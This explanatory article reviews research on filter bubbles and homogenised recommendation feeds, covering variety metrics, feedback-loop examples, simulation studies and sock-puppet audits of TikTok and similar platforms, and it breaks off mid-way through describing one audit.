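# Filter bubbles and repetitive feeds: what the evidence shows about narrowing, and whether users can undo it

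## What do "filter bubble" and "homogenised feed" mean, and how is variety measured?

A personalised feed is a stream of videos, posts, songs or articles that software selects and orders separately for each user, such as TikTok's For You page, YouTube's home page or the For You tab on X (formerly Twitter). The software, called a recommender system or "recommender", chooses items by predicting what each person will watch, like or share. Since 2011 critics have argued that this confines people to a limited range of content, which they call a filter bubble. Others have nearly the opposite worry, that recommenders push everyone towards the same few popular items and so homogenise what different people consume. Researchers have tested both ideas for over a decade, and their findings conflict, partly because they have used the same name for different things.

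### How a personalised feed works

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, compared five social media platforms and found that their feeds all go through similar stages. The platform first gathers candidate posts, which may come from accounts the user follows, from posts those accounts have engaged with, or from strangers whose content resembles what the user has watched. It then scores each candidate and sorts the list. Last, it assembles the feed mostly in order of score, with adjustments such as spacing out posts by the same creator and inserting advertisements.

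The score is above all a forecast of engagement, meaning any action that the platform can record on the spot, such as a like, a comment or time spent watching. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the reason. A platform has no good way to trace how one video on one evening affects its long-term goals, but it learns at once whether the user engaged with that video. X (2026) sets out the arithmetic in the published code for its For You feed. A model estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for every post, and a weighted sum turns those estimates into one number:

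score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so its prediction for a post is the same whether the list holds one post of that type or ten. X then reduces repetition by lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear more than once. TikTok says it also replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, such as those that use the same sound. Both corrections apply to the current list, and neither company describes a target for how varied a person's feed should be over a month.

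The predictions draw on implicit and explicit signals. An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as watch time or skipping. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a like or a press of "Not interested". TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, it can measure how long the user was willing to watch each video, even if they never press a button. The predictions also use other people's behaviour. If a stranger has engaged with the same two videos as you, a third video that the stranger engaged with becomes a likely candidate for your feed.

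None of these readings is the same as enjoyment. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and clickbait thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. Whatever a platform counts, it uses the user's response to today's feed to choose tomorrow's, and this feedback loop could in principle make the feed narrower.

### Pariser's claim, and how it differs from an echo chamber

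The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" and popularised it in a 2011 book of the same name. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), he defined the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", with filters constructing a separate one for each person. *How the net traps us all in our own little bubbles* (Pariser, 2011), a newspaper extract from the book, begins with Google's blog announcement on 4 December 2009 that it would personalise search results for everyone.

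In a 2026 review, *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues quote four of the claims that Pariser's book makes about filter bubbles. The claims are that filters feed people's own ideas back to them, which Pariser calls "invisible autopropaganda", leave less room for chance discoveries, amplify confirmation bias (the habit of favouring information that agrees with what one already believes), and let stories about sex, power and gossip through most easily. These problems need not occur together. A feed full of celebrity gossip may not confirm anybody's opinions, and a feed that does confirm them may still cover many subjects. In an opinion article reprinted as *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser called on companies to make clear when they personalise and to let people "shape and adjust our own filters".

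*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the older term "echo chamber" to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned in 2001 that people online would sort themselves into like-minded groups. The term usually means a setting in which people's views harden because they keep meeting peers and sources that share them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's stricter definition also requires members to discredit outsiders, so that a dissenting voice carries no weight even when they hear it.

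Albert and colleagues say that the user's own choices drive an echo chamber, while the recommender drives a filter bubble. A private chat that shows messages in chronological order can be an echo chamber even though it has no recommender. A feed of nothing but cake decorating is a filter bubble, because a filter bubble does not require a group or an opinion. The distinction is hard to apply to a real feed, because the recommender learns from the user's choices.

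### Narrowing within a feed, and likeness between feeds

Narrowing means that the content in one person's feed or consumption becomes less varied over time. Homogenisation between users means that different people's feeds or consumption become more alike. People often treat the two as the same thing, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose that in January Ana's feed holds two videos each about cooking, travel, music, science and comedy, while Ben's holds two each about football, gaming, news, fitness and fashion. By July both get the same list of videos, two each about cooking, football, music, news and travel. Their feeds have become homogenised, going from no overlap to complete overlap, but neither has narrowed, because each still covers five subjects evenly. If instead Ana saw only cooking videos by July and Ben saw only football, both feeds would have narrowed to a single subject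 and would still have nothing in common.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, turned this distinction into mathematics. They place every item at a point on a line according to its genre. For each user they calculate the average genre of everything that person consumed and the variance around that average, which is a measure of spread. Inter-user diversity is the variance of the averages from one user to the next. Intra-user diversity is the mean of the individual variances. They then define:

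filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

The ratio is high when each person consumes a narrow range of content that differs greatly from what others consume. In their scheme, homogenisation is strongest when each person's range is also narrow but similar to other people's. Low variety in each person's consumption can therefore accompany either a filter bubble or homogenisation, and telling them apart requires comparing what different people consume.

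Suppose genres run from 0 to 10, and Ana watches items at 1, 2 and 3 while Ben watches items at 7, 8 and 9. Their averages are 2 and 8, which gives an inter-user diversity of 9. Each person's own variance is about 0.67, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a filter bubble effect of 13.5. If both switch to items at 4, 5 and 6, their averages coincide and the effect drops to zero, although neither watches anything more varied than before. This definition therefore suits somebody who wants to know whether users see different things from one another, but each person's own variance is more relevant to a complaint that the feed keeps serving the same stuff.

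### Three meanings in the research, and why reviews disagree

Albert and colleagues catalogued what empirical researchers have measured when they use the term "filter bubble". They coded 40 of 116 relevant papers in rounds of ten, stopping when further papers added no new concepts. They also checked the catalogue against seven newer papers and did not need to change it. They found that the studies fall into recurring types according to where the researchers look for the bubble.

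Some studies measure how varied the recommendations are, regardless of what users do with them. This type is called the "algorithmic exposure bubble". Michiels and colleagues, for instance, measured the range of topics and political positions in the recommendations on two news websites. Other studies measure whether the items people click, watch or return to become less varied. Albert and colleagues call this the "user-behavior-narrowing bubble" and give the work of Anwar and colleagues as the standard case. In the "preference-reinforcement bubble", a person's taste or opinion hardens or drifts through repeated rounds of recommendation. A simulation by Gausen and colleagues, which tested how four algorithms affected users' preferences, fits this type, though it also measured exposure.

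The same person can be in a filter bubble by one of these standards and outside it by another. Suppose Ana's feed offers her all ten subjects in a catalogue, but over six months she stops watching everything except cooking, and a questionnaire finds her interests the same at the end as at the start. Researchers who measure her exposure or her preferences will report no bubble, while those who measure her viewing will report a marked narrowing. All of them would be right about what they measured, but because they measured different things, a review can't meaningfully count their findings as one result for the filter bubble and two against.

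Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 34 articles and said they could "confidently conclude" that the filter bubble exists, but their table gives weaker support. It lists four studies that found a bubble by experiment, two that found none, and 27 that merely postulated one, usually in order to propose a cure. (The counts in their text differ slightly.) Papers that offered a solution qualified for inclusion, so a large majority in favour was to be expected. One of the two studies that found no bubble examined an online music service and found that people who followed recommendations bought more of what other people bought. This is evidence that users became more alike, but it does not show whether any one listener's purchases became more or less varied.

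Hassani Saissi, Idrissi and Zellou (2025) likewise reported in *Understanding Echo Chambers in Recommender Systems*, based on 56 studies, that echo chambers and filter bubbles both exist in recommenders. But they define the echo chamber as "also known as filter bubble", so readers cannot tell from this finding which of the two the evidence supports.

Hartmann and colleagues also use one term for both, but they ask why the results differ. Of the 129 studies they reviewed, 76 supported the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 gave mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The results vary with the method used. Studies that map who interacts with whom, mostly on Twitter and Facebook, tend to find clusters of like-minded people, while surveys and other work covering all the media a person uses, including newspapers and television, tend not to. They also describe two earlier reviews. Terren and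 Borge found in 2021 that studies of recorded online behaviour clearly showed echo chambers while studies of self-reported behaviour did not, and Arguedas and colleagues found no evidence for the hypothesis.

A cluster in a retweet network reflects whose posts people choose to share. It may have little to do with what a recommender showed them, and even less to do with whether a feed of entertainment videos has become monotonous. Only a few of the 129 studies looked at short-video platforms, so the tally of 76 against 26 is weak evidence either way about repetitive feeds, and the individual studies matter more than the count.

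### Putting a number on variety

Most measures of variety start by sorting items into categories. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, list the common ones. Category coverage is the simplest:

coverage = number of categories in the feed / number of categories in the catalogue

Coverage takes no account of proportions, so one stray video counts as much as fifty. Entropy corrects this. If the catalogue has M categories and a share p of the feed falls in each, normalised entropy is:

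normalised entropy = −Σ (p × ln p) / ln M

The sum runs over the categories that appear in the feed. The result is 0 when every item belongs to one category and 1 when the items spread evenly over all of them. (Some researchers divide by a figure specific to each user instead of ln M, so published values do not always compare directly.)

Suppose the catalogue has ten categories: cooking, fitness, news, science, football, gaming, music, comedy, travel and fashion. Feed A has ten videos, two each from cooking, news, football, music and travel. Each of these five categories has a share of 0.2, so the sum is ln 5 (1.61). Dividing it by ln 10 (2.30) gives an entropy of 0.70. Coverage is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Feed B has eight cooking videos, one fitness video and one news item. Its sum is 0.64, its entropy is 0.28 and its coverage is 0.3.

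Intra-list similarity works on pairs of items instead of shares. For a list of n items it is the average similarity over all the pairs:

intra-list similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ similarity(i, j), over all pairs i < j

A lower figure means a more varied list. The crudest version scores a pair as 1 if both items share a category and 0 if they do not. Ten videos make 45 pairs. Five of these match in Feed A and 28 in Feed B, so the average similarities are 0.11 and 0.62. Researchers can also calculate similarity from the items' text, sound or images. The result then depends on the model used to compare the items instead of on where the categories are divided.

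Those borders matter a good deal. Suppose a researcher merges the ten categories into five: cooking with fitness, news with science, football with gaming, music with comedy, and travel with fashion. Another researcher goes the other way and splits each of the ten into ten smaller ones, so that cooking becomes baking, barbecue, street food and so on, and every video in both feeds lands in a category of its own. Not one video has changed, but the scores have:

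| Categories in the catalogue | Feed A: entropy | Feed A: coverage | Feed B: entropy | Feed B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

With five categories, Feed A looks perfectly varied. With a hundred, the two feeds have the same entropy, and no ten-video list can score above 0.50. The score also depends on which categories are merged. If the first researcher had merged cooking with travel and news with football, Feed A would have scored 0.66.

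Coarse categories can also hide a change over time. If the eight cooking videos in Feed B went from covering eight kinds of cooking to all being about sourdough bread, the entropy would stay at 0.28 on the ten-category scale but fall from 0.50 to 0.14 on the hundred-category scale. This fits a 2024 finding by Sukiennik, Gao and Li, reported by Feng and colleagues, that the filter bubble appears stronger when items are classified in more detail. A study that finds no narrowing across broad labels such as "food" or "sport" therefore does not rule out narrowing within those labels, which a bored user would complain about.

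Measures of this kind also don't show whether the recommender or the user is responsible for a low score. A low score can reflect a recommender that withholds other material, or a person who wants to watch cooking videos. When Feng and colleagues simulated film viewers, variety fell more slowly if they changed only the viewers, making them more adventurous, than if they changed only the recommender.

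Their own proposal, "bubble escape potential", compares two versions of the same simulated users, one that tries to broaden its viewing and one that relies on the recommendations. In each round, they divide the number of categories recommended to the explorers by the number recommended to the passive users, and then average the results over the rounds. If the explorers get six categories and the passive users get three, the score is 2, which means that exploring brings more variety. A score near 1 means that trying makes no difference, which they interpret as a severe bubble. But a recommender that showed both groups every category would also score 1, so the score has to be read alongside the number of categories each group is shown.

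### Kinds of study

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by whether the data came from real platforms or from a model, and by whether the researchers compared groups that received different recommendations. These two features largely determine what a study can establish.

In a simulation, researchers run artificial users against a recommender for many rounds to see what a given mechanism would do if their assumptions about users held. In a sock-puppet audit, they run automated accounts with scripted behaviour on the real platform to see how the feed responds, though no person behaves so consistently. In data donation, real users give researchers their own platform records, which show what those people saw and did, but the samples are small and volunteers may not resemble other users. Usage logs,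 which companies or browser trackers collect, can show how the consumption of very large numbers of people changes over time, but on their own they rarely show whether the recommender or the person caused the change.

A randomised experiment assigns people to different feeds by chance, so it can show what the difference in feeds caused. Pappalardo and colleagues caution that people in the comparison group still live among people in the treated group and respond to what they post and share, which can make the effect harder to measure. Such experiments also usually need the platform's cooperation, and companies that run them all the time seldom share the results with outsiders. A survey can show what users notice, want and remember doing, but it doesn't record what was in their feeds, and people may not notice what measures of variety detect.

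## Why would a recommender narrow what it shows?

A recommender can narrow a feed without being designed to, because it learns from people's responses to items it selected itself. If someone responds slightly better to one topic, the system ranks that topic higher and shows more of it. The person then watches more of it, partly because there is more of it to watch, and the topic looks even stronger in the next batch of data. The system also shows fewer items from other topics, so it collects less evidence about them, including evidence that could have corrected a mistake.

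### The loop in numbers

Suppose Ana's feed starts as half cooking and half travel, and she engages with 60% of the cooking videos and 50% of the travel videos. At each update, the system gives every topic a share of the feed equal to its share of her engagement in the last round. If c and t are the current shares of cooking and travel:

new cooking share = 0.6c / (0.6c + 0.5t)

Out of the first 100 videos, she engages with 30 about cooking and 25 about travel, so cooking's share of the feed rises to 30/55, or about 55%. In the next round she engages with about 33 cooking videos and 23 travel videos, and cooking's share rises to 59%. Each update multiplies the ratio of cooking to travel by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After ten updates the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and cooking makes up 86% of the feed. After twenty it is about 38 to 1, and cooking makes up 97%.

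A feed that matched Ana's rates of engagement would be 55% cooking and 45% travel. The first update produces that mix, but later updates push cooking above 55% because the formula counts total engagement, which rises with exposure even when her interest stays the same. X's system avoids this error by predicting a probability of engagement for each post. But sorting by probability can narrow a feed even faster, since a system that ranked videos only by Ana's two exact rates would place every cooking video above every travel video. In practice, predictions vary from video to video, so some travel videos would still appear.

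The example also keeps Ana's engagement rates fixed. If she tired of cooking, and her engagement with it fell to 50% by the time it filled three-quarters of the feed, the feed would stay at that mix. An update in the example could take an hour or a month, so researchers use automated accounts to measure how fast real feeds change.

One remedy is exploration, which means showing items the system is unsure about in order to learn whether the user likes them. Suppose the system reserves a tenth of the slots for a random mix, half cooking and half travel. Travel then keeps at least 5% of the feed whatever the ranking does. How far above 5% it stays depends on whether the system learns from the reserved slots:

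| Updates | Travel, no reserved slots | Travel, responses to reserved slots ignored | Travel, responses to reserved slots counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 29% | 31% | 34% |
| 10 | 14% | 18% | 27% |
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 23% |

If the system ignores Ana's responses to the random videos, travel's share of her feed falls towards 5%. If it counts them, the share levels off at about 23%, because her engagement with the random travel videos leads the system to keep putting travel in the other slots too.

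### Popularity bias and likeness between users

The same loop can run across a whole population. An item with an early lead attracts more engagement, so the system recommends it to more people, and their responses extend the lead. This popularity bias gives popular items more exposure than they would get from their appeal alone, and could lead different people to consume more of the same things.

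In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tested the effect of training a recommender on its own output. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item, guided by their own taste and the item's position in the list. In one version, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, it retrained every round on all the choices so far, many of which its own recommendations had influenced.

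The researchers then paired similar users and divided the number of items that both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They compared this overlap with what an ideal recommender that knew everybody's true tastes would produce. When a recommender was trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, it kept rising above that level for every recommender except one that ordered items at random, and users got no more value from their choices. Users who got less value generally had choices that overlapped more with their nearest neighbour's. A recommender that ranked items by popularity had the strongest effect on the population as a whole.

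Chaney and colleagues describe the outcome as a narrower range of items, but they measured overlap between people, so their result is about homogenisation. They also found that methods producing similar overlap can differ in popularity bias. Matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices, made users about as similar as matching items to users by their labels did, but it concentrated consumption on fewer items.

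A more recent simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. It simulated two more years with eight recommenders that retrained monthly, and varied the share of choices that users took from the recommendations, from none to all. On the Amazon data, three recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases when reliance went from none to full. One of them, SpectralCF, also raised the inequality of sales between items from 0.71 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 means all items sell equally. When reliance on SpectralCF rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, grew by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

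On Last.fm, where the catalogue is much larger relative to the number of users, overlap rose by 15% at most, and one recommender reduced it slightly. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which covers online retail, also reports that purchases concentrated on items that were already popular, while the effect on similarity between users varied with the recommender. The feedback loop therefore seems to commonly produce popularity bias in retail simulations, while homogenisation depends more on the recommender and the catalogue.

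### How much depends on the simulated user

Barlacchi and colleagues also measured how evenly each person's consumption was spread over the items they had consumed. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had a more even spread, as did Amazon users to a lesser degree. Yet within every run, each person's consumption became less even over time. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows what individuals consume, and that measuring only the end point hides this.

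But the decline also occurred when users took no recommendations. In that case, they chose from a pool made up of 40% their own past favourites, 40% general bestsellers and 20% unfamiliar items. If a simulated person keeps returning to old favourites, their choices will become less varied even without a recommender. The simulation therefore can't show that recommendations caused the decline, and part of it probably comes from the simulation's rule for how people choose.

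Any simulation needs a rule for how users pick items, called a choice model, and this rule can determine the result. In the cooking example, if the simulated Ana picked videos at random, she would engage equally with both topics, and the mix in her feed would never change. If she always picked the top-ranked video, the leading topic would dominate her feed almost immediately.

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 models of how users choose from recommendations against real behaviour. In some models, users took the top two recommendations. In others, they picked two at random or favoured higher-ranked items to varying degrees. The researchers simulated two years of choices for 2,461 people who had rated films on the website MovieLens, then compared the genres in each simulated history with those the person had actually chosen. With one standard recommender,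 the model that matched best on average was the best match for only 25.8% of users and the worst for 5.7%.

Giving each person the model that suited them best improved the match for three of the four other recommenders tested, but only slightly. The largest improvement was from 0.873 to 0.878, where 1 is a perfect match. Ungruh and colleagues tested how realistic the models were, so we can't tell from their results which published findings about narrowing would change under a better model. The results do show that an average may misrepresent many individuals, which is a serious weakness when the question is about narrowing within one person's feed.

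### Narrowing or accurate learning?

Even in a realistic simulation, a fall in variety would not necessarily mean that the feed had got worse. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues argued that it may only mean the recommender has learned a person's preferences correctly. A new user's feed might cover ten topics because the recommender has no data on them. If they care about only three, a good recommender will drop most of the others, and entropy (a measure of variety) will fall while the feed improves. On this view, narrowing becomes a problem when somebody wants more variety and cannot get it.

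The researchers tested several recommenders with their measure of this, bubble escape potential, and found that the more accurate ones tended to leave users less room to escape. A model called TiCoSeRec included a film the user had actually watched in its top 20 suggestions 25.7% of the time and had an escape score of 1.24. Random recommendations included such a film 0.1% of the time and scored 1.35. The models that focus on the order of recent choices were the most accurate and the hardest to escape. These results come from a language model simulating 200 users over eight rounds, and the simulated users' preferences matched those of the real people they represented about 68% of the time.

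Feng and colleagues also replaced part of each list with random items. They found that replacing up to 30% made the escape score worse, and that the score returned to its original level only at around 70%. This may partly reflect the formula, which divides the explorers' variety by the passive users'. If explorers see six categories and passive users see three, adding two random categories to both feeds lowers the score from 2 to 1.6, although everybody sees more. The result therefore doesn't show that a little randomness reduces variety, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of reserved slots in the cooking example.

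Comparing recommendations with a person's own history can help show whether a recommender is overshooting their tastes or learning them accurately. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, made this comparison using data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. They used an algorithm to sort users and items into densely connected communities. On average, 78% of the items in people's histories came from their own community, compared with 90% of the top 20 recommendations. The increase was largest for people who already stayed mostly within their community, except those so close to 100% that little increase was possible. People who usually chose items outside their community got recommendations slightly more varied than their past choices.

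This happened before any recommendation had influenced anybody's next choice, so a feed can overshoot without a feedback loop. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found something similar in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), when they had language models reorder YouTube's suggestions for 97 Americans with real viewing histories. When told only to personalise, the models made the top suggestions more relevant but politically narrower than YouTube's own order. Ranking for relevance alone favours a person's dominant interest, and a feedback loop can then compound the effect.

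### Exploration on live platforms

Showing an item to test a user's interest risks boring them. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes large experiments on the feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, in which random items from unfamiliar categories brought no significant benefit. The paper's explanation is that the system has little information about such items and tends to overestimate their appeal. Taobao did better by recycling items that its models had scored highly but the feed had never shown. This increased the number of categories that users discovered by 3.47% and the number of videos they watched to the end by 2.62%.

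Other platforms report similar gains from looking for interests that their usual systems miss. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a language model that summarised each person's existing interests and proposed new ones on a video platform with billions of users. The proposed interests accounted for most of the increase in novelty. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that more people used Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, each day in a test that corrected for the influence of past exposure on the training data. Platforms have reason to publicise their successes, so we can learn little from these tests about how often exploration fails. But the gains suggest that ordinary ranking had left some interests untested.

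### The sleep-reminder experiment

The most detailed evidence about untested interests comes from a campaign to reduce viewing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform raised these clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The increase ended once a user had received one clip, so it directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed.

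The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who were not. Of the eligible users, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, the eligible group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the bonus, the estimated increases were 93% at night and 13.5% overall. The gain in total use stayed between 0.8% and 1% for six weeks after the campaign and then became too small to distinguish from zero. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

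Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them such content, it got little evidence that it was wrong, and it stayed in what they call an "inaction zone". In their model, θ is the user's true preference for a type of content, m is the system's estimate, and the feed gives that content a share of m. The quality of the match is 1 − (θ − m)². New evidence with weight w moves the estimate:

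new estimate = (1 − w)m + wθ

The weight grows when the user sees more of the content, because their responses are then more informative. The system changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold, which represents the cost and delay of retraining. Suppose the true preference is 0.4, the estimate is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05. Routine viewing with a weight of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.13, which is too small a change to update the feed. A campaign that raises the weight to 0.5 moves the estimate to 0.25, and the system updates the feed. Match quality rises from 0.91 to 0.98, and the user watches more. Without such a campaign, the topic stays at a low level because the system never shows enough of it to learn the user's preference, unlike in the cooking example, where the topic shrinks step by step.

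The evidence for this account comes from changes in users' feeds, because nobody observed the platform's internal estimates. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher among eligible users, while the share about books was 2.4% lower. These relative changes are small. Gaming went from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the campaign tended to gain the most, as one would expect if the system had revised its estimate of users' tastes. However, celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, which is odd if the whole effect came from the system having underestimated users' interest in celebrities. The researchers did not report whether feeds covered more categories or fewer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about narrowing.

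The researchers considered several other explanations. If the clips had persuaded people to stay up, or had merely been a novelty, the effect should have faded soon after the campaign and stayed close to the clips. The clips might also have worked as advertising for celebrities. To test this, the researchers looked separately at what the system recommended and what proportion of recommended videos people watched. Recommendations shifted towards categories related to celebrities, but people became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrity content. This counts against advertising as the main cause. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same. A general increase in attachment to the app therefore also looks less likely, though the researchers don't rule it out.

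Two further checks are less convincing. Luo and colleagues expected the largest shift towards celebrity videos among people whose feeds had previously held a moderate amount of them, since the system would have had most to learn about these users. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The category figures also combine day and night viewing. The platform takes the time of day into account when it ranks videos, so people who stayed up later may have received more gaming videos simply because those are more popular at night. That would explain some of the shift in content even if the system's estimate of their tastes had not changed, but it would not explain why they kept staying up.

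## How quickly do feeds narrow around test accounts?

On TikTok, the feed of an automated account that likes and rewatches every video about one topic usually shifts towards that topic within 200 videos. How far the feed then narrows varies with the topic, the account's script and the month. The evidence comes from sock-puppet audits, which test a real recommender, unlike the simulations of feedback loops.

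### A week of gaming and food videos

The most detailed measurement of speed comes from *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The researchers ran 42 accounts with American locations from June to August 2024. A third engaged only with gaming videos, a third only with food videos, and a third with both. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each video matched the account's interest, based on its description and hashtags. The account liked every match, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. It skipped every other video after 5–10% of its length. Most accounts ran for about a week and were shown around 3,000 videos.

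The researchers then looked for when the share of matching videos first jumped. On average, this came after 66 videos for the gaming accounts, 93 for the accounts with both interests and 140 for the food accounts. The journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (EPJ Data Science, 2026), also reports that most of the amplification happened within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing.

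The feeds still included other topics. Matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming accounts and 52% for food accounts. After the jump, a gaming account's next video had a 68% chance of being about gaming if the previous one was, and a 67% chance if it wasn't. The feed was almost like random draws from a fixed mix of two-thirds gaming and one-third everything else. This calculation assumes a stable mix, so it could miss a slow drift during the week.

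Accounts that followed the same script varied widely around these averages. In the paper's supplementary tables, gaming filled 53% to 92% of a gaming account's feed, and food filled 37% to 86% of a food account's. (The tables imply averages of about 75% and 64%, higher than the headline figures, perhaps because the two counts leave out different videos.) The two gaming accounts that started on 4 June ended at 53% and 55%, while the two that started on 26 July ended at 91% and 89%. The food accounts ended at under 40% for the June start and over 80% for the July start. The start date therefore made more difference than the choice between gaming and food.

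The accounts with two interests resemble Ana, who liked both cooking and travel, except that they responded equally to both topics. Gaming outnumbered food in eleven of these fourteen feeds, and food outnumbered gaming in the other three. One account saw 2,862 gaming videos and 68 about food, while another saw 1,438 about food and 10 about gaming. If the only cause were that TikTok had more gaming videos or could classify them more easily, gaming should have outnumbered food in every feed. A feedback loop that magnified small early differences could produce opposite outcomes, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

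To measure variety, Baumann and colleagues divided the number of different hashtags an account had seen by the total number of hashtags. This ratio falls in any long stream of videos because common hashtags recur, so its decline during the week is not evidence of narrowing. Comparing accounts is more useful, and it shows that feeds with a larger share of videos matching the account's interests tended to have less varied hashtags. One gaming account whose feed was 65% gaming had a ratio of 0.28, while another at 92% had a ratio of 0.16. The correlation between the share of matching videos and hashtag variety was −0.92 for gaming accounts, −0.80 for food accounts and −0.71 for accounts with both interests, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline.

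Part of this correlation is nearly automatic, since videos on one topic tend to share hashtags. It doesn't show whether the gaming videos themselves became more alike. The researchers also had no neutral account for comparison, because TikTok removed the bots that had no set interest. They found that matching videos had fewer likes than the rest, so personalisation moved these feeds away from the most popular videos, the opposite of the popularity bias in the retail simulations.

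### Agents modelled on two real people

People don't like, rewatch and follow as consistently as these test accounts do. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, tried to build a more realistic simulated viewer. They recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos over 27 sessions, and an automated interviewer asked both about their habits. The researchers then trained a model to use each video's images and sound to predict how long each person would watch it. The two people liked only 6.5% of the videos, and half the time they moved on within about five to seven seconds.

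The researchers ran the resulting agents, Persona A and Persona B, on new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They counted the different categories in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 interactions the count had fallen by 20% for Persona A and 40% for Persona B, and entropy fell similarly. A typical day's feed held about 400 videos on the Chinese platform in the sleep-reminder experiment, so 800 would be about two days of viewing there. Zhao and colleagues report these declines only for Bilibili, so the results don't show how fast feeds narrow on Kuaishou or on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

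A second test, which covered all three platforms, asked how far a feed changes when the user does. Each agent first watched 400 videos in its normal way on an account that had already adapted to it. It then reversed its habits for another 400, watching for a long time where it would have skipped and skipping where it would have lingered. The researchers compared the categories in the two phases using a standard measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

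escape score = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(R‖M)

P is the mix of categories in the normal phase, R is the mix in the reversed phase, and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one mix differs from another. The score is 0 if the mix stays the same and 1 if the two phases have no category in common. If a platform replaced a third of the feed with new categories and left the rest unchanged, the score would be 0.33. Zhao and colleagues call this score "bubble escape potential". Feng and colleagues used the same name for their ratio, but the two numbers are not comparable.

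| | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Persona B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Bilibili responded most to both agents. The other two platforms can't be ranked overall, because Douyin came second for Persona A but a distant last for Persona B. The researchers also report no comparison run in which an agent kept its normal habits for all 800 videos, so some of each score may reflect ordinary day-to-day changes in the feed.

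A high score also doesn't mean that the feed became more varied. When Persona A reversed its habits on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25%, and two categories of music performance that had not been in the top ten rose to a combined 18.5%. But the feed stayed about as concentrated as before, with the ten largest categories making up about half of it in both phases (50.5% and 51%).

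### When cooking crowds out vaccines

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia tested what happens when a harmless interest competes with a contentious one. They ran 68 accounts with American locations. Each account searched for its assigned topics and watched 25 videos on each, then spent up to an hour a day on the For You feed, in most cases for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and audio transcript to judge whether it matched the account's topics. The account watched matching videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

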